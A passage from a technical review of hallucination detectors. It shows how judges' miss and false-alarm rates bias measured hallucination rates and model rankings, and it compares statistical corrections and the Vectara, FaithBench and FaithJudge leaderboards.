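Classifiers also make different mistakes on different kinds of material, but comparisons between datasets are hard to interpret because the annotators and the models that wrote the texts usually differ too. RAGTruth allows a fairer comparison, since the same six language models wrote all of its responses. The table, based on Godbole and Jia's results, gives the miss rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

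| Judge | CNN/Daily Mail | Recent news | Answers to search questions | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 35% / 5% | 34% / 5% | 27% / 17% | 23% / 7% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 37% / 7% | 42% / 6% | 25% / 19% | 18% / 19% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 37% / 12% | 43% / 9% | 28% / 20% | 9% / 51% |
| AlignScore | 37% / 11% | 42% / 8% | 35% / 18% | 35% / 32% |

On news summaries, the three classifiers miss many unsupported sentences and flag few supported ones. On descriptions written from structured data, the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck catches almost all unsupported sentences but also flags half of the supported ones. The recent-news set has only 83 unsupported sentences, calculated from the percentages, so its miss rates could be off by about 10 points in either direction. That is much too little to explain the difference between the two kinds of text.

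This fits the word-overlap pattern. News summaries often reuse the article's phrases, which would lead an overlap-based judge to miss errors. A prose description of a database entry shares few word pairs with the entry, so the same judge would flag correct descriptions. Chunking also raised MiniCheck-7B's false alarms on the data-to-text responses. GPT-4-turbo's false-alarm rate on those responses is only 7%, so the format doesn't make supported sentences hard to recognise.

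Evidence on specialist subjects is more limited and partly contradictory. On ExpertQA's answers to specialists' questions, MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy is only 60%, and GPT-4-turbo's is 61%. Wrong labels explain part of these low scores. Seo and colleagues sampled 50 supported and 50 unsupported ExpertQA items, but only 29 unsupported items remained after they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous items. On the cleaned sample, MiniCheck-7B's macro-F1 was 78.8, the same as GPT-4o's without examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy aren't directly comparable, and the cleaned sample excludes claims that were too vague to check. Even so, the low ExpertQA scores are only weak evidence that classifiers fail on specialist text.

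MiniCheck-7B's score of 89.8 on SciFact is encouraging for scientific claims, but it comes from only 89 items, which are short claims checked against research abstracts. It is not good evidence of how the classifier would perform on a ten-page clinical or legal document. The legal results from Mujahid and colleagues suggest a weakness there, but they have no human labels, so they show only that the scores are unstable.

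Numbers and negation need better tests as well. The 16 rounding cases have no agreed answers. Of the 68 verdicts that Seo and colleagues found to be clear model errors, only about five involved numbers, while in nearly half the model overlooked a detail of the claim. But those verdicts came from general language models such as GPT-4o, and a trained classifier may make different mistakes. The negation experiments do test trained classifiers, but on machine-written rewrites that people didn't label.

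All of these results are for English text, and HHEM-2.3's error rates may differ on summaries in other languages. Translation could change how much wording a summary shares with its source and how the classifier handles negation, so each language needs its own sample of human-labelled texts.

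## Calculation: how classifier errors change a measured hallucination rate

A leaderboard gives each model a single percentage, so a judge's mistakes on individual texts matter through their effect on that number. Let *p* be a model's true hallucination rate, meaning the share of its responses with at least one unsupported claim, and let *q* be the share that the judge flags. The judge has a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*. It flags 1 − *m* of the unsupported responses and *f* of the supported ones, so

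*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(1 − *m* − *f*).

If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of hallucination-free outputs and misses a fraction *m* of hallucinations, a model that never hallucinates still gets a measured rate of *f*, so *f* is the minimum measured rate. Each extra point of true rate adds 1 − *m* − *f* points to the measured rate. Balanced accuracy is 1 − (*m* + *f*)/2, so this factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At 80% balanced accuracy, a true gap of 5 points between two models is measured as 3 points, and at 50% every model gets the same measured rate.

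Statisticians call the factor Youden's J. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that J is the right criterion for choosing a judge to compare models, and that balanced accuracy is equivalent to it. Accuracy, precision and F1 can favour a judge that distorts the measured rates.

Balanced accuracy doesn't determine the floor, however. In Liu and colleagues' RAGTruth test, pplx had *f* = 3.2% and *m* = 31.5%, while gpt-6-sol had *f* = 28.8% and *m* = 5.9%. The factor is 0.653 for both. The table gives the measured rates calculated from these figures.

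| True rate | Measured by pplx | Measured by gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 28.8% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 30.1% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 32.1% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 35.3% |
| 35% | 26.1% | 51.7% |

The measured gap between any two models is the same with both judges, but the measured hallucination rates are very different. Ratios of measured rates are also unreliable. A model with a true rate of 10% hallucinates twice as often as one with 5%, but its measured rate is only 1.5 times as high with pplx and 1.1 times as high with gpt-6-sol. At a true rate of 5%, about 53% of pplx's flags are correct, compared with 15% of gpt-6-sol's.

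Misses and false alarms cancel out when the true hallucination rate *p* equals *f*/(*m* + *f*). The judge overestimates the rate when *p* is below this threshold and underestimates it when *p* is above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same threshold in terms of accuracy. The threshold is 9% for pplx and 83% for gpt-6-sol, so pplx makes models that hallucinate less than 9% of the time look somewhat worse than they are, and models that hallucinate more often look better.

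### When the judge's errors differ between models

If the judge's miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f* are the same for every model, and its balanced accuracy is above 50%, it preserves the models' order on average, because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by a positive number. But judges tend to miss errors in copied text and to flag correct paraphrases, so the judge's error rates can differ between a model that copies much of the source and one that paraphrases it.

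| | Copying model | Paraphrasing model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 4% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 8% |
| Responses flagged correctly | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Responses flagged wrongly | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Measured rate | 4.9% | 10.9% |

The paraphrasing model is slightly more faithful, but its measured hallucination rate is more than twice as high. This happens even though the judge's balanced accuracy is higher on the paraphrasing model (86%) than on the other model (79%).

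Nearly all of the difference comes from false alarms. When hallucinations are rare, most responses are supported, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss. At a true rate of 5%, one extra percentage point of false-alarm rate raises the measured rate by 0.95 points, while one extra point of miss rate lowers it by only 0.05. A small difference in false-alarm rates is therefore enough to reverse the order of the two models. If the judge missed 30% of both models' hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3% of the copying model's supported responses, the order would reverse once it wrongly flagged more than 3.7% of the paraphrasing model's.

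Length can have the same effect when the judge grades each claim separately. If false alarms are independent and occur on 3% of supported claims, the judge flags about 14% of fully supported responses with five claims, 26% of those with ten, and 46% of those with twenty.

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 5%, and each unfaithful response contains one unsupported claim, which the judge misses 40% of the time. Suppose the judge also wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, independently of one another. If one model writes five claims per response and the other ten, their measured rates are about 17% and 28%. The judge misses slightly fewer of the longer unfaithful responses (30% instead of 35%), because it has more chances to flag them for the wrong claim. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain responses, such as heavily paraphrased ones, which would make the increase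 with length smaller.

### Why more articles don't remove the bias

A measured rate also varies by chance, depending on which articles the model summarised. With 1,000 summaries, a measured rate of 6.5% has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.5 points. With 10,000, the margin is about ±0.5 points. Using more articles reduces this sampling error but not the bias from the judge's mistakes. If gpt-6-sol graded 10,000 summaries by a model with a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would be 32% ± 0.9 points, which is 27 points too high.

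Testing more articles can make a wrong ranking look more certain. With 100 articles per model, the expected gap between the copying and paraphrasing models is not statistically significant. With 1,000, it is about five standard errors, which is highly significant even though the ranking is wrong.

Judge errors also increase the number of articles needed to detect a real difference. Suppose two models have true rates of 5% and 7% and are graded on separate random articles. For the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, a perfect judge needs about 1,100 articles per model, pplx about 3,000 and gpt-6-sol about 9,900. Pplx and gpt-6-sol have the same balanced accuracy, but gpt-6-sol's many false alarms add noise. Collot and colleagues' criterion is therefore incomplete when hallucinations are rare, because judges with equal balanced accuracy need fewer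 articles to tell good models apart if they raise fewer false alarms.

### Measured and human-labelled rates

Godbole and Jia compared judges' rates for individual language models with the human-labelled rates in 12 datasets. In the TofuEval meeting summaries, MiniCheck-7B missed 36.3% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the supported ones, so the formula becomes *q* = 9.4% + 0.543*p*. Here *p* and *q* are shares of claims, not of whole summaries.

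| Model | Human-labelled rate | Rate from the formula | Rate measured by MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 11.8% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| Extra | 14.0% | 17.0% | 17.2% |
| E | 19.3% | 19.9% | 21.6% |
| A | 19.9% | 20.2% | 19.1% |
| C | 20.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| B | 22.4% | 21.6% | 21.3% |

The formula has to be right on average because its error rates come from the same claims. Its predictions for individual models could still have been wrong, but all six are within 2 points. The 10.6-point gap between models D and B shrinks to 5.2 points, about as much as the formula predicts. MiniCheck-7B correctly identifies the two best models but mixes up the order of the other four, whose true rates are close together.

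On TofuEval's interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck both have a balanced accuracy of about 69%, but they measured very different hallucination rates. Human labels put all six models between 18.6% and 20.4%, while GPT-4-turbo put them between 6% and 13% and MiniCheck between 30% and 36%. GPT-4-turbo missed 59% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 4% of the supported ones. MiniCheck missed 37% and wrongly flagged 25%.

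The assumption of equal error rates fails for one of these models, which the dataset calls "Model-Extra". Its human-labelled rate is 19.2%, so the formula predicts a measured rate of 10.8% with GPT-4-turbo, but the actual measured rate was 6.3%. Even if GPT-4-turbo raised no false alarms on this model, it must have missed at least 67% of the model's unsupported claims.

The errors grow when claim labels are combined into labels for whole summaries. By human label, 49.0% of Model-Extra's summaries contain an unsupported claim, the highest share of the six models. By GPT-4-turbo's labels, the share is 19.2%, the lowest of the six. With about 100 summaries per model, the human ranking could be due to chance, but the 29.8-point error is too large to be. Across the six models, GPT-4-turbo's average bias rose from 8 points at the claim level to 16 at the summary level. The average bias of the RoBERTa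 model, which overestimated, rose from 13 points to 24.

RAGTruth's answers to search questions are a stronger example of unequal errors. MiniCheck-7B measured a rate of 26.2% for Llama-2-70B, whose human-labelled rate is 3.6%. Even if it caught every unsupported claim, it must have wrongly flagged at least 23% of the supported ones. For GPT-4, it measured 4.3% against a human-labelled rate of 0.6%, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 4%. Mistral-7B's human-labelled rate is more than twice Llama-2-70B's, but its measured rate is lower, at 23.9%. The invented pair shows the same pattern, though the cause here may not be paraphrasing.

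### Wrongly ordered pairs

For each pair of models, Godbole and Jia tested whether the human-labelled rates differed significantly, then ran the same test on the judge's rates. They counted the judge's ordering as incorrect if only one of the tests found a difference, so an error doesn't mean that the judge put the worse model first. They report that GPT-4-turbo ordered 26% of pairs incorrectly, averaged over eight datasets, and MiniCheck-7B 20%, although their results for the individual datasets average 23% for MiniCheck-7B.

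Both kinds of error occur in TofuEval. In the meeting summaries, human labels show five significant differences between models and MiniCheck-7B's labels show none, as shrinkage would produce. In the interview summaries, human labels show no significant differences, but GPT-4-turbo's labels show five. All five must involve Model-Extra, since the other measured rates are within 1.5 points of each other. GPT-4-turbo created these differences by grading Model-Extra more leniently than the other models.

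Neither judge significantly reversed the order of two models that the human labels had separated. Godbole and Jia state that no judge did, but their detailed results include one such reversal by the RoBERTa model on the search answers. Based on the measured rates, the two models are almost certainly Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B.

Inversions are more common if significance is ignored, as when models are compared only by their order on a leaderboard. Six of the datasets have six models each, which gives 15 pairs per dataset. GPT-4-turbo inverted about one pair per dataset on average, and MiniCheck-7B inverted between one and four. Many of these pairs have similar true rates, so the human order is also uncertain.

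### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

Correcting the measured rates of 6.5% from pplx and 32.1% from gpt-6-sol gives about 5% for both. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

The correction requires estimating *m* and *f* from human labels, and its division step enlarges any error in the estimates. Suppose people label 200 supported summaries to estimate pplx's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The estimate has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, which alone gives a corrected rate of 5% a margin of about ±3.5 points. Labelling 200 random summaries and counting the unsupported ones would give a smaller margin, ±3.0 points, without using a judge.

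Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is better than estimating the rate directly from the same number of labels. For a true rate of 50% and a judge with equal miss and false-alarm rates, the judge's balanced accuracy must be above about 85%. By the same formula, a true rate of 5% requires about 96%, well above what any judge achieved in the benchmark tests. Lee and colleagues also tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

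Godbole and Jia tested the correction for MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth. They estimated the classifier's error rates from the claims of one language model, the calibration model, then corrected the measured hallucination rates of the other five. They also tried setting the classifier's threshold so that it flagged the same share of the calibration model's claims as the human raters had, then applying that threshold to the other models. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. Except in the third column, it is averaged over all six choices of calibration model.

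| Data | No correction | Formula, calibrated on GPT-3.5 | Formula, average | Tuned threshold, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 3.9 | 65.6 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 22.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Data-to-text | 15.4 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

On average, the formula made the estimates worse on three of the four datasets. The worst results came from calibrating on very faithful models. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5's claims on CNN/Daily Mail were unsupported, too few to estimate a miss rate. With Llama-2 or Mistral-7B as the calibration model, the formula reduced the error on that dataset to about 2 points, but it still made the estimates worse on recent news. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the model with the lowest error rate.

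The tuned threshold did better on all four datasets because it needs only the total share of unsupported claims, not separate estimates of *m* and *f*. The threshold is set so that misses and false alarms cancel for the calibration model, so they roughly cancel for models with similar true rates. Measured gaps between models still shrink, and the errors don't cancel for a model with a very different true rate or style. Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy instead raised the average error to between 10 and 20 points. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, so it can favour a threshold with many false alarms even when nearly all claims are supported.

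Researchers can also correct a measured hallucination rate with the classifier's precision and recall. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, trained a classifier to mark hallucinated tokens in answers to questions based on Wikipedia articles. They multiplied the share of tokens it flagged by its precision, to remove false alarms, and divided by its recall, to add the misses. Across 30 languages, the 11 models they tested averaged between 7% and 12% hallucinated tokens.

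This works only if precision is the same in the test data and in ordinary use, but precision falls as hallucinations become rarer. A classifier with *m* = 20% and *f* = 5% has a precision of 94% when half of the tokens are hallucinated and 46% when 5% are. Using the 94% figure when the true rate is 5% would give an estimate of 10%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured precision on answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors, so their estimates may be too high. They checked their estimates based on GPT-4's labels against estimates based on human labels and found a correlation of 0.83, but the human raters had labelled the same altered answers, so the check doesn't address this problem.

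### Corrections that make a comparison worse

Using one *m* and one *f* for every model requires fewer labels, but it can't correct a reversed ranking. The correction subtracts the same number from each rate and divides by the same positive number, so it widens the gaps without changing the order. For the invented pair, a shared *m* = 30% and *f* = 5% would give about 0% for the copying model and 9% for the paraphrasing model. The gap, already in the wrong direction, grows from 6 points to 9. With separate error rates for each model, the formula recovers the true 5% and 4%.

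Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same effect in real data. An LLM judge, Mistral Large, graded the factual correctness of answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The same arithmetic applies to hallucination rates. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33.0 points lower, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points lower, which excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with a balanced accuracy of about 55%, compared with 69% for Qwen.

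Correcting the two models separately gave a gap close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide, too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and not sharing a correction between models whose rates clearly differ. That check requires labels for every model, so it saves much less labeling effort.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

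Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating *m* and *f*. People label a random sample of a model's responses, and the judge grades both the sample and a much larger set. PPI estimates the judge's bias as the judge's rate minus the human rate on the sample, then subtracts that estimate from the judge's rate on the large set.

Suppose a judge flags 32% of 10,000 summaries as unsupported. People label 500 other summaries, chosen at random, and find 6% unsupported, while the judge flags 33% of the same 500. The judge's rate is 27 percentage points too high on this sample, so the PPI estimate is 32% − 27% = 5%.

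A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two rates:

*p* = 6% + λ(32% − 33%).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how informative the judge's verdicts are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for choosing it and for the resulting uncertainty. At a true rate of 5% and with a very large number of verdicts, the best λ is about 0.5 for pplx and 0.14 for gpt-6-sol. With these values, 500 human labels are as informative as about 750 without a judge when using pplx, and about 550 when using gpt-6-sol. Ordinary PPI with gpt-6-sol would make the 500 labels only as informative as about 120 without a judge, because gpt-6-sol raises many false alarms.

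Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with 40 to 50 labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Even the PPI++ intervals are far too wide to rank models whose hallucination rates differ by one or two points.

In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead, but it overestimated the gap at 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true gap of 4.8. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI is also biased if unsupported responses are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the responses being graded. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A developer who reuses old labels for a new model therefore has to assume that those rates haven't changed,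 while PPI needs a fresh random sample from each model.

Newer variants try to get more from each label. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a second classifier to predict when a judge will agree with people, so as to use only the verdicts likely to match. In its test on about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference 68% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings in which earlier results determine which models people compare next, so that labels can go to the pairs hardest to separate. Both papers deal with human preferences. For faithfulness, the gain would depend on the judge's false-alarm rate on each model, which still has to be measured with human labels.

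## Leaderboard comparisons: how the choice of judge changes model rankings

Vectara has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023 and now ranks more than 100 language models on it, using only HHEM to grade them. Some of the same models also have human labels in FaithBench and grades from an LLM judge called FaithJudge. Comparing these with HHEM's grades can show how much the ranking depends on HHEM.

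### Vectara's old and new leaderboards

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail articles, with a median length of about 217 words. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, an August 2025 copy of the project's documentation, describes the procedure. Vectara prompted each model to summarise the core information concisely, using only the passage. Some models refused some documents, often because a single word triggered a content filter, so Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 documents that every model had summarised.

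By August 2025 the best models were hard to tell apart. HHEM flagged between 5 and 16 of 831 summaries (0.6% to 1.9%) for each of the top 25 models. It therefore raised few false alarms on these models, but the rates don't show how many hallucinations it missed.

In late 2025 Vectara launched a replacement, partly because of this clustering at the top.

| | Original leaderboard | New leaderboard |
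|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000, mostly news | 7,731, from fields including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Length | Median 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Classifier | HHEM-2.1 (August 2025) | HHEM-2.3 |
| Prompt | Summarise using only the passage | Also forbids inference, preambles and summaries over 20% of the article's length |
| Articles counted | Those that every model summarised | Those that the model in question summarised |
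| Availability | Public | Not public |

The threshold is still 0.5. Each model also has an answer rate, which is the share of articles it summarised instead of refusing. Vectara's chart of the top 25 includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%. The leaderboard was still using HHEM-2.3 and the non-public articles in May 2026, according to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co.

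Most rates rose sharply at the launch, and the order changed too.

| Model | Original leaderboard, August 2025 | New leaderboard at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on the reasoning setting | Over 10% |
| Grok-4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Not listed | 13.6% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite went from 44th place to first. It was half a point behind gpt-oss-120b in August and more than six points ahead at the launch.

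Vectara attributes the higher rates to longer and harder articles, and it did find higher rates on longer articles and on more complex ones. But it measured those rates with HHEM. If HHEM wrongly flags more summaries of technical manuals than of news stories, the same pattern would appear even if the language models summarized both equally well.

The new classifier may also have raised the rates. In Vectara's test on RAGTruth summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76% of the unsupported summaries at every document length, while HHEM-2.1-Open caught at most 38%. If the closed HHEM-2.1 behaved like the open version, a model with a true hallucination rate of 10% would have had about 4% of its summaries correctly flagged before the change and about 8% after it, even with the same articles. The old articles and summaries are public, so Vectara could separate the effect of the new classifier from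 that of the new articles by running HHEM-2.3 on them.

The prompt has less effect on the size of the rates, but it makes them easier to interpret. A model that adds a reasonable inference has disobeyed the prompt, so there is a better case for counting the addition as an error. The ban on preambles should also remove openings such as "The passage describes", which might have raised some models' scores.

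### How well Vectara has tested HHEM-2.3

Vectara tested HHEM-2.3 on human-labelled responses from RAGTruth and TofuEval. Its balanced accuracy was about 78% on TofuEval's interview summaries. On the meeting summaries, it was 78% for transcripts shorter than 4,608 characters (roughly 800 words) and 86% for longer ones. HHEM-2.3 detected 59% of the unsupported summaries for the shorter meeting transcripts and 73% for the longer ones, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% and 1% of the supported summaries, respectively.

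A judge with these error rates underestimates the hallucination rate of any model whose true rate is above about 4% to 6%. Gemini-3-Pro's measured 13.6% would mean a true rate of 17% to 19%. This correction assumes that the error rates on meeting transcripts also apply to the leaderboard's articles, which include device manuals and run to about 24,000 words. Vectara's test did not include any of those articles. If the judge's false-alarm rate on them were 10%, Gemini-3-Pro's true rate would be well below 13.6%. The RAGTruth results may also overstate HHEM-2.3's accuracy if Vectara trained it on RAGTruth's training set, as it did HHEM-2.1-Open.

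Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard. It sells access to HHEM-2.3, and its announcement of the new leaderboard recommends HHEM and a hallucination corrector to customers. In August 2025 the old leaderboard also ranked Vectara's own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, fifth, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. There is no sign that Vectara manipulated the result, but it supplied the model, the judge and the articles. A sample of human-labelled summaries from the new articles would be a much better basis for trust than a test on other datasets.

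### Ten models under human labels and under HHEM

FaithBench allows a direct comparison between human labels and the leaderboard for ten language models, because its passages came from the original leaderboard. The table gives the share of each model's 75 summaries that human annotators labelled as containing an unwanted hallucination, and the share containing a hallucination of any kind, including benign and questionable ones. The last two columns show the leaderboard at two times.

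| Model | Unwanted | Any kind | HHEM rank in the FaithBench paper | HHEM rate in August 2025 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% | 1 | 1.5% (1) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 61.3% | 2 | 1.9% (2) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% | 68.0% | 3 | 5.0% (7) |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0% | 69.3% | 4 | 6.6% (9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 77.3% | 5 | 5.4% (8) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0% | 82.7% | 6 | 4.6% (5) |
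| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 85.3% | 7 | 2.8% (3) |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 65.3% | 80.0% | 8 | 4.0% (4) |
| Command-R | 68.0% | 92.0% | 9 | 4.9% (6) |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% | 84.0% | 10 | 9.5% (10) |

Bao and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard generally agrees with the human ranking of ten models. In the published version, which has 75 passages, the leaderboard orders 6 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human ranking when only unwanted hallucinations count, and 5 when all kinds count. A random order would invert about 22 pairs. In the preprint, which has 66 passages, the leaderboard inverts 5 pairs when only unwanted hallucinations count.

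Tamber and colleagues got a much less favourable result a few months later. When they counted all kinds of hallucination, they found 16 inversions between the human ranking and the leaderboard. A random order would do at least that well about 15% of the time. FaithJudge's ranking had 6 inversions.

The two teams share several members and used the same human-labelled summaries, so the jump from 5 to 16 needs explaining. But Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had chosen, while Tamber and colleagues, at least when measuring accuracy, used the worst label that a majority had chosen. The majority rule lowers the share of summaries with an unwanted hallucination from 57% to 53%, and the share with any kind from 77% to 73%. Changes of that size could reverse the order of a few pairs of models with similar rates, but probably not ten.

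A change in the leaderboard explains the jump much better. Using the published FaithBench labels throughout, the inversions are as follows.

| Human labels | Leaderboard order in the FaithBench paper | Leaderboard order in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted only | 6 | 14 |
| Any kind | 5 | 18 |

The August table also lists a newer version of Gemini-1.5-Flash, with a rate of 3.4%. Using that entry changes both figures in the last column to 15. The count of 16 is therefore close to what the later leaderboard order would give under either way of combining the labels. The leaderboard's two orders also differ from each other on 15 of the 45 pairs (12 with the newer Gemini).

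The later inversions are also larger. With 75 summaries per model, each human-labelled rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. In the older order, all six inversions on unwanted hallucinations involve models within 8 points of each other, so the human ranking could have those pairs in the wrong order. In the August order, 10 of the 14 inversions involve models at least 12 points apart. Seven of the 14 involve Qwen2.5-7B, which has the highest human-labelled rate of the ten models but the third-lowest HHEM rate.

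Part of the disagreement could come from the articles. FaithBench contains only passages on which judges often disagreed, and Bao and colleagues warn that its ranking may not hold for ordinary passages. Qwen2.5-7B might do badly on hard passages and well on easy ones. But the older leaderboard order also came from a mixture of easy and hard articles, and it matched the human labels closely. The remaining explanations are a change in the classifier version or in the models. The FaithBench table doesn't date its leaderboard column, so it is uncertain which HHEM version produced those scores. At least one model did change, since the August leaderboard used a version of Claude-3.5-Sonnet dated five days after the FaithBench preprint.

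The comparison with FaithJudge is also uneven because FaithJudge graded the same summaries that the annotators had labelled, whereas HHEM's ranking came from the whole leaderboard. Some of HHEM's 16 inversions may therefore come from differences in the articles rather than wrong verdicts. Running HHEM on the 750 labelled summaries and ranking the models by the result would be a fairer test.

### How FaithJudge works

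FaithJudge is an LLM judge whose prompt contains an article, other summaries of it that people have annotated, and the new summary to be graded. Each annotation marks the suspect words, gives the related passage in the article, and labels the problem unwanted, benign or questionable. The judge then decides whether the new summary is consistent with the article.

Each FaithBench article has summaries by ten models. To test the judge, Tamber and colleagues hid the annotations for one summary, gave the judge the other nine with their annotations, and compared its verdict with the hidden label. The table shows the balanced accuracy on summaries labelled either unwanted or consistent. For comparison, the middle column gives results for the FACTS Grounding prompt, which includes no annotated summaries.

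| Language model used as judge | FACTS Grounding prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |

The annotations help every model except Llama-3.1-8B, and most of the gains are over 10 points. Tamber and colleagues chose o3-mini as the standard judge. Its verdicts on all 750 summaries show where the remaining errors are.

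| Human label | Flagged | Passed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 81% |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 40% |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 13% |

FaithJudge misses 19% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations, while HHEM-2.1-Open misses about 92% of them. When Tamber and colleagues tested the judge with three labels (consistent, benign and unwanted), it correctly labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, so the leaderboard uses a two-way verdict.

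FaithJudge has been described as tending to flag too few summaries. For Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, it flagged fewer than the annotators had labelled unwanted. Across all ten models, however, it flagged 421 summaries, more than the 396 labelled unwanted, because it also flagged many benign and questionable ones. It is too lenient mainly on the models that hallucinate most, as would be expected from its miss rate of 19% and false-alarm rate of 13%.

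FaithJudge becomes stricter as the number of annotated summaries in its prompt rises, catching more hallucinations but also wrongly flagging slightly more consistent summaries. In one strict published verdict, it flagged three statements in Grok-3's summary of an article about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. The article calls the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic" and says that there were no reports of casualties from an earlier explosion, while the summary calls the chemical carcinogenic and says that there were no casualties. The summary also says that the plant had moved from Xiamen, but the article says only that Xiamen was the original planned site. Tamber and colleagues defend the first flag because, they argue, there is too little evidence that paraxylene causes cancer. A more lenient reader might accept the sentence about casualties.

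Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the habits of one group of annotators. The same people labelled the nine examples and the hidden summary, so a judge that copies their treatment of borderline cases will agree with them more often, even where other careful readers would differ. The examples also show the judge mistakes that other models made on the same article. A new model may make different mistakes, and the test with nine examples can't measure how well FaithJudge catches errors that none of the ten original models made.

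FaithJudge also works only on articles with annotated summaries. Annotating ten summaries for each of the 7,731 articles on Vectara's new leaderboard would require more than 77,000 summaries, about a hundred times as many as FaithBench has. The FaithJudge leaderboard uses 72 FaithBench articles and 439 sources from RAGTruth. On the RAGTruth sources, FaithJudge's balanced accuracy is about 85% for each of the three tasks, compared with 75% to 82% for the same judge with the FACTS Grounding prompt.

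### The same models under FaithJudge and HHEM

Twelve models in the first FaithJudge ranking also appear on Vectara's August 2025 leaderboard. FaithJudge's hallucination rates cover summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. They are higher than Vectara's partly because FaithJudge's test set includes the hard FaithBench articles.

| Model | FaithJudge rate (rank) | HHEM rate (rank) |
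|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (experimental version) | 7.6% (1) | 1.1% (3) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 10.2% (2) | 0.7% (1) |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 11.9% (3) | 1.2% (4) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.5% (4) | 0.8% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.9% (5) | 1.9% (6) |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% (6) | 1.5% (5) |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 16.0% (7) | 4.4% (9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.4% (8) | 4.0% (8) |
| Phi-4 | 17.0% (9=) | 4.7% (11) |
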